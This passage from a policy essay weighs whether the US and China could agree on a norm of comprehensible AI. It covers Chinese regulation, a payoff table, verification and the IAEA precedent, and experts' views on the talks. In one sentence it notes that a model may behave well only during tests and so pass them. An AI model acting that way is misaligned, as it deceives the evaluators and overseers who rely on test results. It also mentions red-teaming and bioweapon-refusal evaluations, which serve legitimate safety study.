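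Step 1 is broadly true, but both governments also want speed. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that in spring 2026 Chinese officials first treated Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking ability, as American hype. They then began to worry that American firms would build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support shared practices on misuse and crisis communication, but also expects China to deploy AI agents faster. Former White House official Julian Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that senior officials in Washington openly mocked AI safety until Mythos appeared. Even in September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times'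 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Step 2 is the weakest. The CAC already gets acceptable answers from chatbots without knowing how they work. A government can also control a model by limiting who may use it. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and giving access only to approved users. It adds that China could easily adapt its existing review of AI content to restrict models for safety reasons. An official who wants to keep a hacking model away from criminals has to know what the model can do, but not how it reasons. Officials do need to know how a model reasons when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them. Step 2 therefore holds for loss of control, but not for most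 of what the CAC does now.

The burden in step 3 depends on what the rule demands. Sheehan (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's specialist on Chinese AI, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China built its registration and testing system without dramatically slowing innovation. This is a close observer's judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers only the first three levels of legibility. A rule about reasoning could be far more burdensome, because a developer that had to make its models write down every step might end up with a slower or weaker product.

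Compliance can also crowd out more useful work. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories' testing for the most extreme risks was nowhere near the American level, partly because the laboratories already had so many official requirements to meet.

Step 4 conflates a state's ability to keep a promise with its ability to show a rival that it has done so. Even the first ability is doubtful. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all rely on developers to report on their own systems, which does not replace outside checks. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, adds that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law consistently.

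The second ability is harder still. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the promise unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise that AI be "understandable" would lead to the same dispute, because American officials would have no agreed way to check a Chinese agency's claim that it understood a model.

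### An illustration with numbers

A small example with invented numbers can show when a treaty would change what states do. Two rival states each decide whether to require comprehensible AI. A state that adopts the rule gains *b* in control over its own systems and loses *c* in capability. It also gains *g* if its rival adopts the rule, because the rival's AI is then less likely to cause a cross-border accident.

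A state therefore gets *b* − *c* if it adopts alone, *g* if only its rival adopts, and *b* − *c* + *g* if both adopt.

| Case | *b* | *c* | *g* | It adopts alone | Only its rival adopts | Both adopt | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Military AI | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Military AI at a higher cost | 1 | 6 | 4 | −5 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

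In the civilian case, adopting the rule raises a state's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, so both states adopt it without a treaty. In the first military case, adopting lowers a state's payoff by 2 whatever its rival does, so neither adopts and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is a treaty. When the burden of adopting rises to 6, both states would lose by adopting together, so no treaty is worth making.

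More generally, a state adopts alone if *b* is greater than *c*, and a joint deal is worth having if *b* + *g* is greater than *c*. A treaty makes a difference only when *c* is between *b* and *b* + *g*, or between 1 and 5 with the military figures.

A shared interest in domestic control (*b*) helps most where a treaty is least needed. When *b* is large, states act without a treaty. They need one only when *b* is too small to outweigh the drawbacks of acting, and the value of the rival's restraint then has to make up the difference.

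A treaty on military AI would also need a way to detect cheating. A state that signed and secretly ignored the rule would get 4 instead of 2. Suppose its rival would drop the rule on discovering this, leaving both with 0. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating brings 4 × (1 − *p*) on average, so complying is better only if *p* is above one half. A more burdensome rule would need better inspection. If the burden of complying were 4 instead of 3, *p* would have to be above three quarters.

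Sheehan and Wagman both say that the rivals can do without trust, but they describe different rows of the table. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. This proposal fits the civilian row. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and wants shared warning signs with enforceable brakes. This argument fits the military row, where Sheehan's approach would leave both states at 0.

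The two states in the example are identical, but in practice a country that is behind in AI may lose more by slowing down. Military AI also covers very different systems. An army has good reason to want to understand the software that orders its spare parts, and would lose little by insisting on it, so *b* may exceed *c* there too. *c* is highest for systems such as missile defences, where a delay of a few seconds could lose the engagement.

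### What could a civilian rule still add?

Even if both states would regulate civilian AI anyway, they would use different forms and tests. A common format would make the new incident channel more useful. An official in Beijing who received an alert about an American model could then read a record with familiar fields: who runs the model, which dangerous abilities its developer tested for, what it did and who stopped it.

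Common tests would probably add more. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who is also at Carnegie, compares them to crash tests for cars, but notes that AI tests in both countries are at an early stage and mostly lack common standards. Models also change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. Singer suggests that the two governments discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

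Some evidence suggests that test results could be compared. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results of Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks as similar to his company's. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. If both governments had accepted the test beforehand, Chinese officials would have found that result harder to dismiss as American propaganda, and could have repeated the test on the model's next version.

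Helping a rival test its models can be in a government's own interest. Harm from a badly tested Chinese model would spread beyond China, so the United States gains if Chinese testing improves. But a method for detecting a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much each technique improves safety against how much it increases capability. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

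A rule could also keep governments from reversing their policies. Washington's attitude to AI safety shifted within about a month in 2026 and could shift back. In the civilian example, suppose that fiercer competition raised the cost from 2 to 3.5. Each state would then prefer to drop the rule, although each would still be 0.5 better off if both kept it than if both dropped it. A treaty signed while the cost was still 2 might keep them from dropping it.

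### The nuclear precedent

States already let foreigners check their domestic records in one very sensitive field, nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country keeps its own accounts of this material, and the agency's inspectors check them.

The operator of a plant measures the material that arrives and leaves. A national authority collects these records and reports them to the IAEA. The operator periodically takes stock of all the material on the site, and inspectors count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material.

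Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. Its books should show 105. If the stocktake finds 104.8, 0.2 kilograms are unaccounted for, which may be a measurement error. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms might be enough for a bomb, so inspectors have some idea of when a gap becomes alarming.

The division of labour would suit AI in one respect, because the national regulator does most of the work and foreigners only check it. China also has experience of it. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that IAEA inspectors work there alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. The essay presents this arrangement as a useful precedent for AI, even though both bodies sit within Party-led ministries.

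However, the treaty recognises China and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, so their nuclear safeguards agreements exclude weapons programmes and cover only the civilian facilities that each government chooses to open to inspection.

AI is also harder and riskier to inspect than plutonium. Bookkeeping works for plutonium because any that leaves a building is missing from it, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the books would still balance. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing much nuclear physics, but no instrument measures whether an official understands a model. Inspection is riskier because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas an inspector can confirm a quantity of plutonium without learning how to build a weapon.

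Nuclear and AI inspections can also miss work that is never declared. Before 1991 Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites while it pursued a bomb elsewhere, and the IAEA later sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. An AI laboratory could likewise leave an internal model undeclared.

Computer chips, unlike models, can be counted, so many proposals for verification start with data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries first share information with an international agency, which would later add on-site inspections. It predicts that such an agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, the government whose restraint Washington values most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes both powers. Under its draft treaty, each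 would use its own intelligence agencies to check the other, and the language on satellites and other remote sensing is borrowed from Cold War treaties. These methods suit a limit on how much AI anyone builds, because a satellite can find a large data centre, but satellite images can't show whether anyone understands the model inside.

Chinese and Western scholars are working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They stress that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. The United Nations paper lists possible tools such as audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that confirms what a developer has done, and protection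 for employees who report false claims.

An audit of explanations might be the nearest equivalent to a stocktake for a legibility norm. A home regulator would keep protected logs of AI agents' decisions, and foreign inspectors would pick 20 at random and ask the regulator to explain each one from the log. If an agent had moved a customer's savings because of a rumour about her bank, the regulator would have to find the rumour and the step at which the agent acted on it. This would test the regulator's competence without giving the inspectors access to the model. They would still see some private and commercial information, and the audit would become less useful as models wrote down less of their reasoning.

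### Would Beijing bargain in good faith?

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects that a shared interest in domestic control would not support an international rule. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on China and AI at President Biden's National Security Council. He points out that China sent diplomats to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the United States sent technical experts. He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology and catch up.

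McGuire links this to China's long distrust of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He adds that an agreement on AI safety would be impossible to verify. He proposes "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls, to extend America's lead from eight months to eighteen or more, until Beijing has its own reasons to want limits on American AI.

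McGuire's case is strong against any rule that would slow China down, but much weaker against one that requires what the CAC already demands, because a state has little reason to cheat on a rule it benefits from following. His remedy could also backfire. A wider gap might make American restraint more valuable to China, as he hopes, but China would also give up more by restraining itself. The gap has since narrowed. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the leading Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public American ones.

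The September agreement on an incident channel shows that the two governments can agree on something without a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. But they might not use the channel. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line built for such emergencies, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

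Kimmel nevertheless thinks talks can work if they start small. Writing before the September summit, he proposed a working group on one or two subjects. It would begin with easy exchanges of information and move on to technical cooperation. He also wanted both governments to draw on company and university experts, and suggested that Washington ask for public comments, as it had done for tariff talks.

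Kimmel polled 13 people to choose the subjects. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. They rated 12 topics for value and feasibility. The former officials gave better than even odds of productive talks to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined both ratings across the two groups, the leading topics were chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and renewed talks on nuclear risk. The sample is tiny and came largely from his own contacts. Still, none of the leading topics was comprehensible AI itself, so a legibility norm would probably have to enter the talks as a means to something else, such as part of a test for bioweapons risk.

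The Carnegie authors share more of McGuire's caution than their conclusions suggest. Sheehan and Singer both reject a bargain that would trade looser US chip controls for Chinese safety measures, and Sheehan would end the talks if that were all Beijing wanted. Unlike McGuire, they think talks are useful before pressure has worked. Sheehan argues that American officials can learn from a long technical conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, even if they cannot take promises on trust.

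Chips may be harder to keep out of the discussion than the Americans hope. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls them the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Its three authors think the conditions for comprehensive cooperation are limited, but they see room for broad cooperation in specific areas, above all in keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals. They are research assistants at a university centre, so the article shows what Chinese scholars can publish and is only indirect evidence of government policy.

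### Objections to the rule itself

Governments may want people to understand different things about AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes fundamental differences between US and Chinese priorities, including on the role of the United Nations. Shared wording can hide such differences. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, the aim may be to protect Chinese technology from foreign threats rather than to protect users. Negotiators could respond by agreeing on which records to require without agreeing on their purpose. Both states could require the same protected logs of agents' actions, then use them to look for different things. This works for documents and logs but less well for tests, because a test has to look for something specific. Shared tests would have to be limited to dangers that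 both sides recognise.

Disclosure to rivals can expose secrets. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers would have at least as much to lose. Singer would forbid officials to share specialised biological knowledge or the methods they use to extract sensitive data from models. According to the Fudan paper, an American requirement to route chips through the United States for testing raised Chinese concerns about tampering and hidden backdoors. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would presumably raise more.

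This objection has a good answer for civilian AI, since companies can disclose to their own regulator and foreigners need to see only the methods and perhaps a summary of results. A military rule would need real verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the conflict between transparency and security as one of the main challenges. In one scheme it describes, the rivals would install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both had checked, where they could test a model without revealing its contents. Until they have built and tried something like this, the objection still applies to military AI.

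A legibility norm might also make censorship look respectable. A government that tests chatbots for criticism of its president could claim to be meeting an international duty to oversee AI. Kimmel thinks Washington and Beijing will never agree on censorship, and Sheehan warns that many parts of the Chinese system conflict with American values on free speech. China built that system without an international norm, so refusing to write one would not dismantle it. The greater risk is in countries that have not yet decided how to regulate chatbots. Negotiators could reduce that risk by limiting the rule to dangerous abilities and the actions of agents, and by requiring explanations for the people affected as well as for officials, though China might well resist explaining decisions to the people affected. China also suspects that a rule would spread American values, since Bessent said in May that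 the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI practices and "roll those out to the world".

Finally, a civilian rule would miss many of the most dangerous uses. It could still address part of the problem, because armies adapt commercial models, and it could address more if it covered models that developers use only internally. It would not cover weapons, and *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political challenges for detailed rules on mobile AI devices in fields such as weaponry.

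McGuire went further in spring 2026 and called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", the only military capability in which both powers would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November appears to contradict this, though AsiaOne reports that he also said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. An army can use AI to prepare a decision and still have a person make it, so neither president had to give up much.
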